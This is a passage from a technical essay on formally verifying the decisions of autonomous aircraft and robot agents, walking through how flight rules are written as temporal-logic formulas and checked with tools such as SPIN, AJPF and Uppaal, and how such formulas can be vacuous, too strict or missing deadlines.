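The 2023 version of the directive appears to be still in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement matters less to an engineer doing model checking than to a lawyer, because the engineer can check whether an agent ever fires without an operator's approval, whatever the weapon is called. But the definition determines which weapons need the directive's additional review by senior officials, and so which developers have to produce the evidence.

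The British authority requires the aircraft to match a pilot's performance. The Pentagon is more concerned with keeping the use of force under human judgement, which a weapon could undermine even if it made better decisions than its operator.

### Checking choices instead of outcomes

Most of these demands concern what happens in the world: no more accidents, no shots outside the permitted area. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that engineers should instead verify what the agent chooses, given what it believes.

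Nobody has an exact model of the physical world, so nobody can say for certain what effect an agent's action will have. A better model reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The agent's possible decisions, however, are few enough to search completely, and this is the main reason for verifying them rather than their effects.

They also appeal to the way people judge one another. We say that a person acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see. Aircraft certification applies at most this standard to pilots, and usually just assumes that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will try to keep the aircraft safe. An agent's goals and intentions are written in its program, so engineers can check them rather than assume them, as they must with a person.

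The core requirement is that the agent never adopts a goal that it believes will lead to harm. With B for "believes" and I for "intends", it comes out roughly as

`G (B harmful(g) → ¬I g)`

for each goal g. An agent that breaks this rule has a fault in its decisions. If an accident happens although the rule holds, the investigators should look at the agent's information, or at the machinery that carried out its commands.

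Fisher and colleagues give the example of a satellite that has to keep to a path around the Earth. No one can prove that it will always stay there, because gas venting from a broken fuel line can push it off. They therefore use two requirements. The sensors must ensure that if the satellite leaves its path, it comes to believe that it has. The agent must then form an intention to return, and they verified that it does. They also tried to show that, under suitable conditions, the agent would always eventually get back on its path. That attempt failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move somewhere new could arrive while the agent was still correcting its position, and the satellite then tried to go to two places at once. They found this bug without a detailed model of orbital mechanics.

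They could also prove properties under weaker assumptions. When they allowed thruster faults that the agent could not repair, they could still prove that eventually the agent either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem. This guarantee may be more useful to an operator because it holds even when such faults occur.

#### The false belief that kills

The obvious objection is the agent with the broken altimeter: a well-meant choice based on a false belief can still kill someone.

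An agent that never polls its detect-and-avoid sensor never believes that another aircraft is near, even if the sensor works. It therefore satisfies every property of the form "if the agent believes there is danger, it avoids it". At a minimum, the list of properties must also require the agent to look, for example "the agent polls the traffic sensor at least once a second". A model checker can test this too, because polling is something the agent does.

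An enemy may also deliberately give the agent false beliefs, using jammers, decoys or network intrusions. The comparison with a conscientious person who had incomplete information is then weaker, because we expect a competent soldier or security analyst to suspect deception. For civil aircraft, the Civil Aviation Authority similarly says developers must demonstrate that an autonomous system is protected from false or misleading data.

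Fisher and colleagues reply that checking the agent's choices is one part of a larger analysis, and that a separate part must establish how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are. For example, CAP 722 divides collision avoidance into five functions: detecting the threat, assessing it, selecting a manoeuvre, performing the manoeuvre, and reporting back to the remote pilot. Model checking the agent covers the assessment, the selection and the decision to report. Sensor trials must cover detection, and flight tests or simulation must cover the manoeuvre.

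Even if the agent always chooses the right manoeuvre, avoiding a conflict still depends on the sensor and on the manoeuvre working. Suppose that the sensor detects 99% of approaching aircraft and that the right manoeuvre works 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, the aircraft avoids 0.99 × 1 × 0.999, or about 98.9%, of conflicts. Of the roughly 11 failures in 1,000 encounters, ten come from the sensor and about one from the manoeuvre, so further work on the agent would not reduce them.

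The separation does make the assumptions explicit. In another of Fisher and colleagues' examples, a robot searches for survivors after a disaster. They verified that it leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. If we also assume that its sensors detect every person, we can conclude that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. A reader can see that this assumption fails for someone buried under rubble, and can ask for trials with rubble.

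A proof about an agent's choices is good evidence that the agent will not cause an accident by deciding badly. But a developer who offers only this proof as a reason to fly an aircraft over a town has not met the objection. The reply succeeds only where someone also checks what the proof does not cover.

### When a person is in command

Both starting points keep a person involved. As a general principle, CAP 722 requires every unmanned aircraft to be under the command of a remote pilot, although one pilot may be responsible for several aircraft. Some systems propose an action and wait for confirmation, while others evaluate the situation and act alone. The same aircraft may do both, since the regulator accepts that a system may need full authority when a collision is imminent and a pilot on a slow radio link could not react in time.

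Human-machine teams add requirements about communication. The agent should report what it knows, wait for an acknowledgement and leave the decision to the person in command. Suppose a headwind has made the aircraft use more fuel than planned. The agent tells the pilot how much is left and that the aircraft can still reach airports A and B. It then waits for an acknowledgement, because the pilot may not have read the message. The pilot chooses an airport, and the agent flies there.

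Each of those steps can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the wind may strengthen while the agent waits for the pilot's reply, so the agent sends a second report saying that only B is now in reach. If the reply "go to A" then arrives, the pilot may have been answering the first report. One remedy is to number the reports and have the agent act only on a reply to the latest one. A model checker is good at finding this kind of fault because it tries every order in which the messages could arrive.

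The agent's wait needs a limit too. The rule "never divert until the pilot has acknowledged" is safe in that it preserves the pilot's authority, but if the radio fails, an agent that obeys it will circle until the fuel runs out. The requirement has to state how long the agent waits, what it does afterwards, and which decisions it may then take alone. The last is needed even when the pilot is on board, as in the air-taxi copilot.

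The Civil Aviation Authority's position on how quickly a person must be able to step in has become less clear. In 2015 it observed that all civil operations had assumed a competent human who could take direct control within a few seconds and always had enough information to follow the situation. It expected to keep that requirement for the foreseeable future. The section on autonomy in the current edition omits the passage, though a remote pilot is still defined as someone who can intervene at any time. The authority now also sets out six levels of automation, from none to full, and no intervention is possible at the highest level.

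At the level below that, "high automation", the remote pilot no longer receives flight information, yet a "fall back ready" human is supposed to take over when something exceeds its safety limits. That person may know nothing about the last hour of the flight, so the agent's handover report must contain everything the pilot needs, including which information is missing, such as the aircraft's position if the agent has lost it. A checker can establish that the agent sends such a report whenever it detects a loss. Trials with people are again needed to find out whether a tired pilot can absorb the report in ten seconds.

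### From "a competent pilot" to a list of requirements

Together, the civil demands amount to "behave as a competent pilot would". Fisher and colleagues call this human equivalence. They concede that it is difficult to specify, and suggest starting from the published Rules of the Air because these describe how an ideal pilot behaves. The demands in CAP 722 go beyond those rules, so a fuller first attempt might have six requirements. The numbers in them are placeholders, and pilots and engineers would have to settle the actual values.

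1. The agent follows the right-of-way rules. If it believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on, for example, it turns right. *Checkable.* The rule supplies both the condition and the action, and the engineer has to decide which sensor reports should make the agent believe "head-on".

2. The agent answers air traffic control. Within ten seconds of receiving a valid instruction, it either starts to comply or reports that it cannot. *Checkable once someone supplies the time limit*, which could come from measurements of how long pilots take.

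3. The agent keeps its information current. It polls the traffic sensor at least once a second and treats any position more than three seconds old as unknown. *Checkable.* This is the requirement that stops an agent from passing the others through ignorance.

4. The agent leaves the pilot's decisions to the pilot. It never changes destination without a reply to its latest report, unless the link has been down for two minutes. *Checkable, exceptions included.* Every exception gives away some of the pilot's authority, and the checker can list the situations in which the agent would use it.

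5. The agent copes with emergencies. CAP 722 requires it to handle the same range of emergencies as a manned aircraft, and a failure of the decision-making software must not itself reduce safety. *Partly checkable.* A model checker can confirm that the agent has a response to every failure on a list, and that a backup takes over if the agent stops, provided that the backup is in the model. It cannot confirm that the list is complete, and pilots earn much of their reputation in emergencies that nobody had listed.

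6. The agent uses good judgement when the rules conflict or run out. *Resists formalisation.* If another aircraft approaches head-on and there is a hillside to the right, a competent pilot does not turn right. Engineers can rank the rules for the conflicts they foresee, and a checker can help by finding states in which two rules demand incompatible actions. It has no way to tell whether the ranking is sensible. Experienced pilots can judge that, by watching the agent fly those cases in a simulator and saying where they would have done something else.

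## Turning flight rules into formulas and checking the agent program

The right-of-way rules are easier to check than the other requirements for a competent pilot. A group at the University of Liverpool and the Virtual Engineering Centre tried this on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked three flight rules, first on a small model and then on a program written in Gwendolen. In 2014 the group checked a larger agent against 23 properties. Their papers print the rules, the formulas and much of the code, so readers can follow each translation and look for what it left out.

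### Three rules in English and in logic

The British Rules of the Air were about 15,000 words long, and some relied on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. The group chose three rules that were fairly clear, applied to an ordinary flight and involved no heights or distances. They also wanted rules that could conflict.

- When two aircraft approach head-on, or nearly so, and might collide, each must turn right.
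- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They wrote the first set of formulas for SPIN, a general-purpose model checker that reads models in its own language, PROMELA. With the names shortened, the formulas are:

`G (approaching → direction = right)`

`G ((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬approaching) → ¬(direction = right))`

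`G (taxiingToRunway → taxiClearance)`

In the first formula, `approaching` has to cover both "head-on, or nearly so" and "might collide", so whoever builds the sensor unit decides what counts as nearly head-on. The formula also binds only one aircraft, although the rule applies to both. The third formula covers only the taxi out to the runway, so an aircraft that taxied in without permission after landing would not violate it.

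Under the second rule, a pilot could get the instruction to turn right from the traffic pattern, signals on the ground or a controller, and the group combined all of these in `toldOtherwise`. They also wrote "not right" where the rule has "left", so an aircraft that should turn left but flies straight satisfies the formula.

The second rule does not contain the condition `¬approaching`. If the aircraft is near an aerodrome and needs to change heading to follow its route while another aircraft is coming straight at it, the first rule requires a right turn and the second forbids one. Without the extra condition, no agent could satisfy both formulas in that state, and the checker would report a failure whichever way the agent turned. The condition gives priority to collision avoidance. Most pilots would probably agree with that, but it is an interpretation of the law, and a regulator should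 know that an engineer made it.

The SPIN model had four processes that exchanged messages: the mission agent (called the Executive), a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager could send alerts at any moment, so SPIN had to check every possible order of alerts. When the sensor unit reported an approaching aircraft, the Executive switched to an emergency-avoidance state and set its direction to the right. Once the other aircraft had passed, the Executive went back to what it had been doing. The model contained no positions or speeds. All three formulas held, and each check took milliseconds and a few megabytes of memory.

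### The same rules on a Gwendolen agent

Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, point out that the Liverpool approach depends on the formula meaning what the rule means and on the model faithfully representing the real aircraft. The Liverpool group's second experiment partly addressed the need for a faithful model. The group wrote the Executive as a Gwendolen program that could later fly an aircraft in a simulator, and checked the program itself.

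The program had 44 plans, up from 36 in the version that Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, had described earlier. It starts with the beliefs that it is waiting at the ramp and has no direction of travel, and with a goal to run its start-up procedure. Once it is in normal flight, it decides what to do about other aircraft in five steps:

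1. The agent asks the sensor unit for a report.
2. When the report arrives, it asks the navigation manager for one too.
3. It adopts a goal to make a decision, with both reports attached, for example `makeDecision(objAppr, changeHeading)`.
4. If the sensor unit has reported an approaching object, the agent adopts the goal of avoiding it, whatever the navigation manager wants.
5. The plan for that goal ends normal flight, replaces the current direction with "right", and adds the beliefs that the agent is in emergency avoidance and that an object is approaching.

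The conflict between the rules is settled in step 4. The formulas for this agent refer to its beliefs:

`G (B approaching → B direction(right))`

`G ((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right))`

`G (B taxiing → B taxiClearance)`

The second formula no longer includes the exception for approaching aircraft. If the agent ever believed that it was near an aerodrome, that it should change heading and that an object was approaching, and nobody had told it otherwise, the first formula would require a belief that the second forbids. The agent satisfied both formulas, so it never holds that combination of beliefs, presumably because it does not record the need to change heading once it has decided to avoid something. The result is sound, but it depends on a detail of how the agent records its beliefs that the formulas don't show.

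The earlier version of the study also prints the taxi rule as `G (B taxiing → ¬B taxiClearance)`, where the "not" is almost certainly a misprint. An agent that waits for clearance before it taxies would fail this formula, and one that never asks for clearance would pass. The later paper has the formula right, but the error shows how easily one symbol can reverse a rule. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the formulas back into ordinary language, so that people with no training in logic can compare them with the requirements. The misprinted rule would then read "whenever the aircraft is taxiing, it does not believe that it has clearance", which a pilot could see is wrong.

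### How AJPF runs the program

The checker for the Gwendolen agent was Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF. A Gwendolen program runs through an interpreter, a Java program that reads the plans and carries them out. An ordinary Java virtual machine executes the interpreter once from start to finish. AJPF runs it on Java PathFinder, a virtual machine developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, Java PathFinder saves the program's state, follows one branch, and later comes back to follow the others. AJPF adds access to the agent's beliefs and goals, so it can test a formula along every branch.

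Most of the branching comes from the agent's surroundings. Louise Dennis gives an example in a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. An agent has two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations of obstacle and path. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priorities, the agent still behaves correctly in three of them. In the fourth, where it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, it follows the path instead of stopping. Dennis describes this as typical of the errors the method finds.

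The formulas can refer to more than beliefs, and Dennis and colleagues define each operator in terms of the running program:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B p | p follows from the agent's current beliefs |
| Goal p | p is one of the agent's goals (the papers write this as G, which here means "always") |
| I p | p is a goal and the agent has selected a plan to achieve it |
| A p | the last action that changed the surroundings was p, and this agent took it |
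| P p | p is true in the simulated surroundings, whether or not the agent has noticed |

Checking one rule on the Gwendolen agent took minutes to hours, mainly because the virtual machine had to execute so many Java instructions for each state. One of the group's later runs visited only 365 distinct states but executed 1.7 billion instructions, or about 4.6 million per state. SPIN has no interpreter to run, and its model of the Executive was much simpler.

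Assumptions about the environment can reduce the time and number of states needed for model checking. Dennis checked a cruise-control agent in an environment where any combination of signals could arrive at any time. The check took 32 minutes and 17 seconds and involved 4,906 states. She then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. Checking the same property now took 8 minutes and 22 seconds and involved 1,677 states, but the proof no longer covered drivers who accelerate when it is unsafe or press both pedals at once.

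AJPF takes longer than SPIN, but it checks the code that the agent will run in operation. The check happens before operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down. SPIN is better suited to early design, when an engineer may change the model many times a day, and AJPF to a program that is nearly finished. Both need a model of the agent's surroundings. In the AJPF version, the sensor unit, navigation manager and air traffic control were simple stand-ins written in Java.

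### A planted error and a deliberate left turn

Webster and colleagues put a realistic mistake into the program to test whether AJPF would catch it. They changed the plan for step 4 so that an agent that needed to avoid an approaching aircraft and correct its heading adopted both goals, with no priority between them. Near an aerodrome, the agent began to turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the avoidance formula.

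This is fairly weak evidence that the method finds bugs, because the group knew where the fault was and already had a formula that matched it. It does show that the formula can fail, which is not true of every formula.

The group then gave the agent a reason to break the rule. Suppose the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left. Because the two aircraft face each other, its left is the agent's right, so if the agent obeys the rule and turns right, both will move to the same side. A sensible pilot would turn left instead. The group rewrote the sensor unit to report the other aircraft's apparent intention, and added plans for the agent to turn left if the intention is "left" and right if it is "right" or unknown.

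The new agent would fail the original avoidance formula, so they replaced it with three. One of them is

`G ((B approaching ∧ B intention(right)) → B direction(right))`

and the others cover "left" and "unknown". The agent satisfied all three, along with the aerodrome and taxi formulas.

An engineer who rewrites a formula whenever the program fails it can get any program to pass. In this case the group had an independent reason for the change. It argues that pilots have always had to depart from the letter of the rules to stay safe, and that the agent only does what people would expect of a human pilot. Having pilots approve the new formulas before anyone runs the checker would be safer still.

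Turning left also depends on information that the plain rule did not need. A gust can also drop the other aircraft's wing, and if the agent responds by turning left while the other pilot follows the rule and turns right, they turn towards each other. The three formulas cannot reveal this because they contain no check on whether the reported intention is correct.

### Twenty-three properties and the idea of airmanship

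Airmanship is pilots' term for the good judgement that the rulebook does not cover. It includes checking the fuel before take-off, diverting when the weather changes and, occasionally, breaking a rule for the sake of safety. No official document defined it, so for the 2014 study Webster and colleagues interviewed experts and turned their answers into requirements. Of the 23 properties, eight come from the Rules of the Air and 15 from airmanship.

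| Subject | Properties | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft | 3 | Enter the avoidance phase if it believes there is an intruder |
| Distance alerts | 2 | Do the same in flight if the sensor gives a 500-foot or 1,000-foot alert |
| Measured distance | 1 | Never come to believe that another aircraft is within 500 feet |
| Clearance | 1 | Taxi, line up and take off only if it believes it has the matching clearance |
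| Weather | 1 | Stay at the ramp if it cannot contact a destination that has poor visibility or low cloud |
| Attention | 7 | Keep polling each of its seven subsystems (for the traffic sensor, only in the cruise or avoidance phase) |
| Mission | 2 | Pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop |
| Fuel | 4 | Hold a fuel reading before taxi, cruise and approach, and eventually delete each reading |
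| Closed airspace | 2 | Change route when it receives a notice of closure |

All but one of these needed only a model of the messages the agent receives. The exception, the measured 500-foot separation, needed a model that included distances.

Some of the airmanship requirements would sound odd to a pilot. One is that after completing the mission, the agent should stop trying to complete it. Nobody has to tell a person this, but a program may carry on if no plan removes the goal. Interviews can miss such requirements because experts rarely mention mistakes they have never seen anyone make. The group does not present its list of 15 as complete.

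The published Rules of the Air are finite, and D. Liu wrote sixty of them as formulas in a Liverpool master's thesis mentioned by Webster and colleagues. Liu concentrated on writing the formulas, not on checking an agent against them, but the thesis suggests that temporal logic can express far more of the rulebook than the first three rules.

### "Eventually" sets no deadline

The three properties about other aircraft come from three different rules. Aircraft that meet head-on must turn right. A commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. No aircraft may fly so close to another that it creates a danger. Webster and colleagues translated all three into the same formula:

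`G (B intruder → F B emergencyAvoid)`

They justify this by the aircraft's design. Once the agent enters the avoidance phase, a separate route planner works out a path to the right and around the intruder, and the flight control system follows it. The agent can do nothing else to avoid a collision, so entering that phase amounts to taking "all possible measures".

The argument holds for this aircraft, but unlike the 2011 version, the formula doesn't mention turning right, so the agent would still pass with a planner that steered left. If a later version of the agent could also climb or warn the other pilot by radio, entering the avoidance phase would no longer be everything it could do. The formula would still hold, but it would no longer express the second rule.

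The `F` ("eventually") is a bigger problem because it sets no time limit, so the agent could wait any length of time. In the group's flight simulation, the traffic sensor detected aircraft up to 20,000 feet away. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 160 knots each would close that distance in about 37 seconds. An agent that always entered the avoidance phase after 40 seconds would still satisfy the formula, because the model doesn't include positions and so can't represent a collision.

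Sogokon and colleagues describe "always, if P then eventually Q" as a very common kind of specification, so many other properties have the same weakness. A better formula includes the deadline:

`G (B intruder → F≤5s B emergencyAvoid)`

This requires the agent to enter the avoidance phase within five seconds. Webster and colleagues suggest Uppaal and PRISM, two model checkers that can handle such limits. AJPF cannot, because it does not represent how long a step takes. Some flight rules would be awkward to formalise even in a tool that models time. One requires an aircraft to clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so after landing", and someone would have to turn that into a number of seconds.

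Dennis describes one way around the limitation, used for a platoon of vehicles that drive close together. She and her colleagues checked the agent's program with AJPF and checked the deadlines on a much simpler Uppaal model of the same agent. This proves the deadlines only for the simple model, so someone still has to make sure that the program behaves the same way.

An engineer could also set a limit in AJPF by counting events instead of seconds:

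`G (B intruder → (¬newRound U B emergencyAvoid))`

Here `newRound` is true whenever the agent starts another round of polling its subsystems. The formula requires the agent to enter the avoidance phase before the next round begins. If tests show that a round never takes longer than half a second, the formula gives the agent at most half a second to react. This time limit depends on measurement, but the proof still applies to the real program.

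### Properties that are trivially true

A formula of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so an agent that never polls its traffic sensor can pass the avoidance formula. Logicians say that such a property holds vacuously, and the checker reports the same success as it would for an agent that detects traffic and avoids it.

The 2011 program shows that even a sensible design can come close to this. In the printed plan, the agent adds the belief that an object is approaching *after* it sets its direction to the right. If no other plan adds that belief, the avoidance formula only tests whether an agent that has already begun to avoid something keeps going the right way, so an agent that discarded every report from the sensor unit would pass. The planted error was detectable because the faulty agent began to avoid the other aircraft and then changed direction.

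There is a simple check for a formula that never gets tested. The engineer asks the checker to prove that the condition never occurs:

`G ¬B intruder`

The property that the agent never believes there is an intruder should fail. The counterexample is then a run in which the agent does believe there is one, which shows that the avoidance formula's condition can occur. If the checker proves the property instead, the avoidance formula is trivially true, and proving it shows nothing about avoidance. A second check removes the condition from the avoidance formula and tests whether the agent always eventually enters the avoidance phase anyway. If it does, the agent's response doesn't depend on intruders.

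For an agent that ignores its sensor, it is better to change the formula. The operator P refers to the simulated surroundings and not to the agent's beliefs, so

`G (P intruder → F B emergencyAvoid)`

fails if an intruder is there and the agent takes no notice. It may also fail for a harmless reason, such as an intruder that appears and vanishes between two polls. The engineer then has to state how long an intruder stays in range, which is a useful assumption to have in writing.

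None of these checks can reveal cases where the real sensor would miss an aircraft, because the model includes only intruders that its sensor can report.

The cruise-control example has the opposite difficulty. Dennis wanted to show that the car keeps returning to a state in which it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The car brakes only when it *stops* believing that it is safe, so a car that never believed this would never brake and so fail the check for a trivial reason. Dennis reasonably added a condition to exclude those runs, but every added condition leaves more behaviour unchecked, so the engineer should be able to defend each one.

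### Old beliefs and overstrict formulas

Other properties depend on how the agent deletes its beliefs. Six of the seven properties about attention have the form `G F B polled(x)`, which means that at every point in a run, the agent must believe, then or later, that it has polled subsystem x. The seventh, about the traffic sensor, requires this only once the agent believes it is in the cruise or avoidance phase. These formulas check for repeated polling only because the agent regularly deletes the belief. If it never did, a single poll of each subsystem would satisfy them.

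The weaker of the two properties about closed airspace may have this problem. It requires that after any notice of closure, the agent eventually believes it has put a diversion into effect. The group's full list of the agent's beliefs at the end of one mission shows that the agent still believes it has put its taxi and cruise routes into effect, even though the aircraft is back at a ramp. If it keeps beliefs about diversions in the same way, then after one diversion it could ignore every later notice and still satisfy the property. The stronger property mostly fixes this. It requires the agent to ask the planner for a route based on the new notice, receive a diversion and then send the order to fly it. The property expresses the request and the order as actions, so an old belief cannot satisfy either step.

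A formula can also be stricter than its rule. The weather rule forbids an aircraft from beginning a flight in certain conditions. The formula requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp forever if those conditions ever hold while it is there. An agent that waited an hour for the fog to lift and then departed legally would fail the check.

The repair uses another temporal operator, "release". `q R p` means that p must hold up to and including the moment when q becomes true, and for ever if q never does. A formula closer to the rule is

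`G ((ramp ∧ badWeather) → (¬badWeather R ramp))`

where `badWeather` stands for all the forbidden conditions together. The aircraft must stay at the ramp until the weather improves and may then leave. "Until" would be wrong here, because the weather may never improve.

Webster and colleagues use "release" for the mission property, so the agent is released from its goal of completing the mission when it believes the mission is complete. They admit that this is strict, since the agent isn't allowed to drop the goal even when it decides that the mission is impossible. The formula is also too lax in one way, because it begins with "eventually" and would therefore accept an agent that dropped its goal halfway through the flight and took it up again later.

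### The old fuel reading

The best evidence for the method is a bug that nobody planted. The 2014 agent had already flown in the group's flight simulator when they ran AJPF on it. Most of the properties held, but some did not. One of those that failed was

`G (B fuel(level, L, N) → F ¬B fuel(level, L, N))`

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. The formula requires the agent to eventually delete every fuel reading. AJPF visited 28 new states and found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds.

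The group ran the check again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each stage. The violation occurred at the end of the mission, when the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh, in Shetland, and was waiting at the ramp. The agent still held the belief `fuel(level, 200, 2)`, which means that the second fuel message reported 200 litres.

They first suspected the plans for approach and landing, because that is where the agent last asks for a fuel reading, but those plans deleted the reading correctly. They then went through the rest of the program and found that the agent received a reading at three points but deleted one at only two. The missing deletion belonged at the start of the mission, after the agent had planned its route to the runway, and they added it to one plan. AJPF checked the corrected agent in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds and found no errors,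 less than a day after it had found the bug.

The successful run took about 21 times as long as the one that failed. A checker can stop at the first violation, but it has to explore every reachable state to prove that there is none. The successful run covered 365 states and returned 261 times to states it had already visited.

An agent that keeps an old fuel reading may believe it has two different amounts of fuel, only one of which is correct. If it uses the wrong one, it could approve a route that the aircraft does not have enough fuel to fly. The simulated flights had not revealed this because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so either reading would have led to the same decision. To expose the bug, a tester would have had to send the aircraft towards Sumburgh with too little fuel to land. The checker did not need this scenario because the formula concerns the leftover belief rather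 than the accident it might cause.

On the other hand, somebody had to think of the formula. The three properties about checking the fuel before taxi, cruise and approach require only that the agent holds a reading, so an agent with two readings passes them. The formula that caught the bug isn't quite right either. It has no deadline, so an agent that deleted each old reading long after the new one arrived would satisfy it and still have two readings for a while. The actual danger is closer to

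`G ¬(B fuel(level, L1, N1) ∧ B fuel(level, L2, N2))`

for any two different amounts L1 and L2. It is common to see a better property only after the first one has failed.

### A robot in a nuclear store

Researchers still use Gwendolen and AJPF. For example, in *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety agent for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Unverified software navigates, while the agent monitors the distance to the nearest obstacle and overrides the navigation if the robot gets too close. The requirement is that the robot stops immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

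They wrote the requirement in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English and produces the formula automatically. This prevents slips such as the stray "not", but it doesn't decide what the requirement should be. FRET can express time limits. AJPF cannot, so "immediately" became "eventually":

`G (B too_close → F B stopped)`

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave real-time checking to future work. The requirement for a robot 5 centimetres from a drum of nuclear waste is mainly that it acts in time.

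The agent has a single plan. When it comes to believe `too_close`, it sends the command to stop and then adds the belief `stopped`. Because this belief is based only on having sent the command, the agent can believe the robot has stopped while its wheels are still turning.

AJPF reported that the property holds. However, the code that Benjumea and colleagues print for the simulated surroundings generates only one signal, `stopped`, at random, and never generates `too_close`. The listing is an excerpt, so the full program may generate `too_close`. If it does not, the agent never believes that it is too close to anything, and the property is trivially true.

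The physical tests did exercise the condition. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, sometimes while it was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. These tests are good evidence that the plan works, but they don't show whether the proof adds anything. To find out, the team could use AJPF to check `G ¬B too_close` in the same surroundings. If the check failed, that would show that the proof covers the condition too.

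## Translating a cognitive-architecture agent for a model checker

AJPF could check the Gwendolen agent's own code because a Java program interprets it. Researchers checking Soar agents instead translated the agents' rules into the input language of an existing model checker. The checker's result applies to the agent only if the translated model behaves as the agent does.

### What a translator has to preserve

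Soar's rules propose and apply operators, and a fixed procedure selects which operator to apply. Many model checkers instead require the engineer to list, for each variable, everything that can change it. A translator therefore has to split up the rules and group their contents by variable.

Soar also has no type declarations. A programmer can compare a throttle reading with 0.9 without stating whether the reading is a fraction or a whole number. The model checker requires a type, so the translator has to infer it from how the rules use the variable.

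The hardest part to translate is the selection procedure. Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, set it out in steps, which come down to this:

1. If the rules require exactly one operator and none prohibits it, Soar selects it. If they require two, or require and prohibit the same one, Soar reaches an impasse.
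2. Otherwise, Soar lists the operators that some rule has proposed as acceptable and removes any that a rule has rejected or prohibited.
3. It removes each operator that is worse than another candidate.
4. If any remaining operator is marked "best", it removes all those that are not.
5. It removes operators marked "worst", unless they all are.
6. If several operators are left and the rules mark them as indifferent, Soar picks one by a method the programmer has set, such as at random. Without that mark, the operators tie and Soar reaches an impasse.

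Suppose a drone has lost its radio link, and its rules propose three operators: "continue", "climb" and "return to base". One rule rejects "climb" because the airspace above is closed, and another prefers "return to base" to "continue". Soar removes "climb" in step 2 and "continue" in step 3, so the drone turns back. If the programmer forgets the second rule, "continue" and "return to base" tie, and Soar creates a substate to resolve the tie. A translated model that just picks one of the two would show the drone acting before the real one has chosen an operator.

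### Soar to CSP, for flight clearance

*How to Soar with CSP* (O'Halloran, 2008) was an early attempt from QinetiQ, a British defence company. O'Halloran wanted to obtain flight clearance for autonomous aircraft by reducing certification to steps small enough for a machine to check. He separated the question of whether the agent's behaviour is safe from the question of whether the implementation matches the agent.

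O'Halloran defined a subset of Soar designed for formal analysis and modelled it in CSP (communicating sequential processes), a notation that describes a system as processes exchanging events. A prototype translator, Soar2Csp, turned agents written in the subset into CSP, and the model checker FDR2 searched the result. He also identified "healthiness conditions" that any Soar agent should meet, whatever its mission. The abstract doesn't list them, but a plausible one is that the agent never reaches a tie that none of its rules can resolve. Such conditions are attractive because an engineer can check them before anyone has described the mission.

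O'Halloran also reported a verifiable implementation of the CSP-based agents on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. An aircraft with such a chip would run an agent built from the checked model, so the agent and the model would be less likely to differ. The later projects instead kept the original Soar program as the agent and checked a translation of it. O'Halloran published only a short talk abstract with no measurements, which gives some reason to think the design is sensible but less reason to think it works.

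### Soar to Uppaal, for an engine failure

An earlier translator by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, from 2018, converted Soar rules for the model checker Uppaal. They tried it on an automated copilot with 15 rules for taking off in a large aircraft. The copilot monitors the airspeed and makes the standard callouts, such as "airspeed alive" at 80 knots. If an engine fails between 80 knots and V1, the crew abandons the take-off. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to brake and still stop in the distance available. If an engine fails above V1, the crew continues the take-off and deals with the failure in flight.

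The translator turned each rule into a timed automaton (a state machine with a clock) with two states, Start and Run. The rule's conditions guard the transition from Start to Run, and its actions happen on that transition. A separate scheduler checks whether the agent has reached its goal and, if not, broadcasts a signal that triggers the rules whose conditions are true. The translator handled only two of the twelve kinds of preference its developers counted in Soar, and did not yet handle arithmetic in a rule's actions.

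When the group checked the normal take-off, Uppaal stopped with an unexpected error because a variable had gone out of range. Soar reaches an impasse if nothing in its memory changes, so the programmers had added a counter that kept changing while the copilot waited for new data. In the flight simulator, something always happened before the counter grew too large, but Uppaal also explored a run in which nothing happened. How soon the real copilot would fail depends on the largest integer its software can hold, which may be much larger than Uppaal's. A tester with a background in aviation would have had little reason to look for the fault, because it came from a workaround for Soar.

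Two of the printed formulas are weaker than their English descriptions. The first description requires the "airspeed alive" callout when the airspeed is greater than 80, but the formula has the condition `airspeed == 80`. If the modelled speed jumps from 79 to 81, the condition is never true and the property holds even without the callout. The second description requires the copilot to abandon the take-off if an engine fails below the threshold speed. The formula requires only that the rule for the callout runs once the variable `abandon` is true. It includes neither the engine nor the speed, so a copilot that never noticed the failure would pass.

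### The take-off rule in nuXmv

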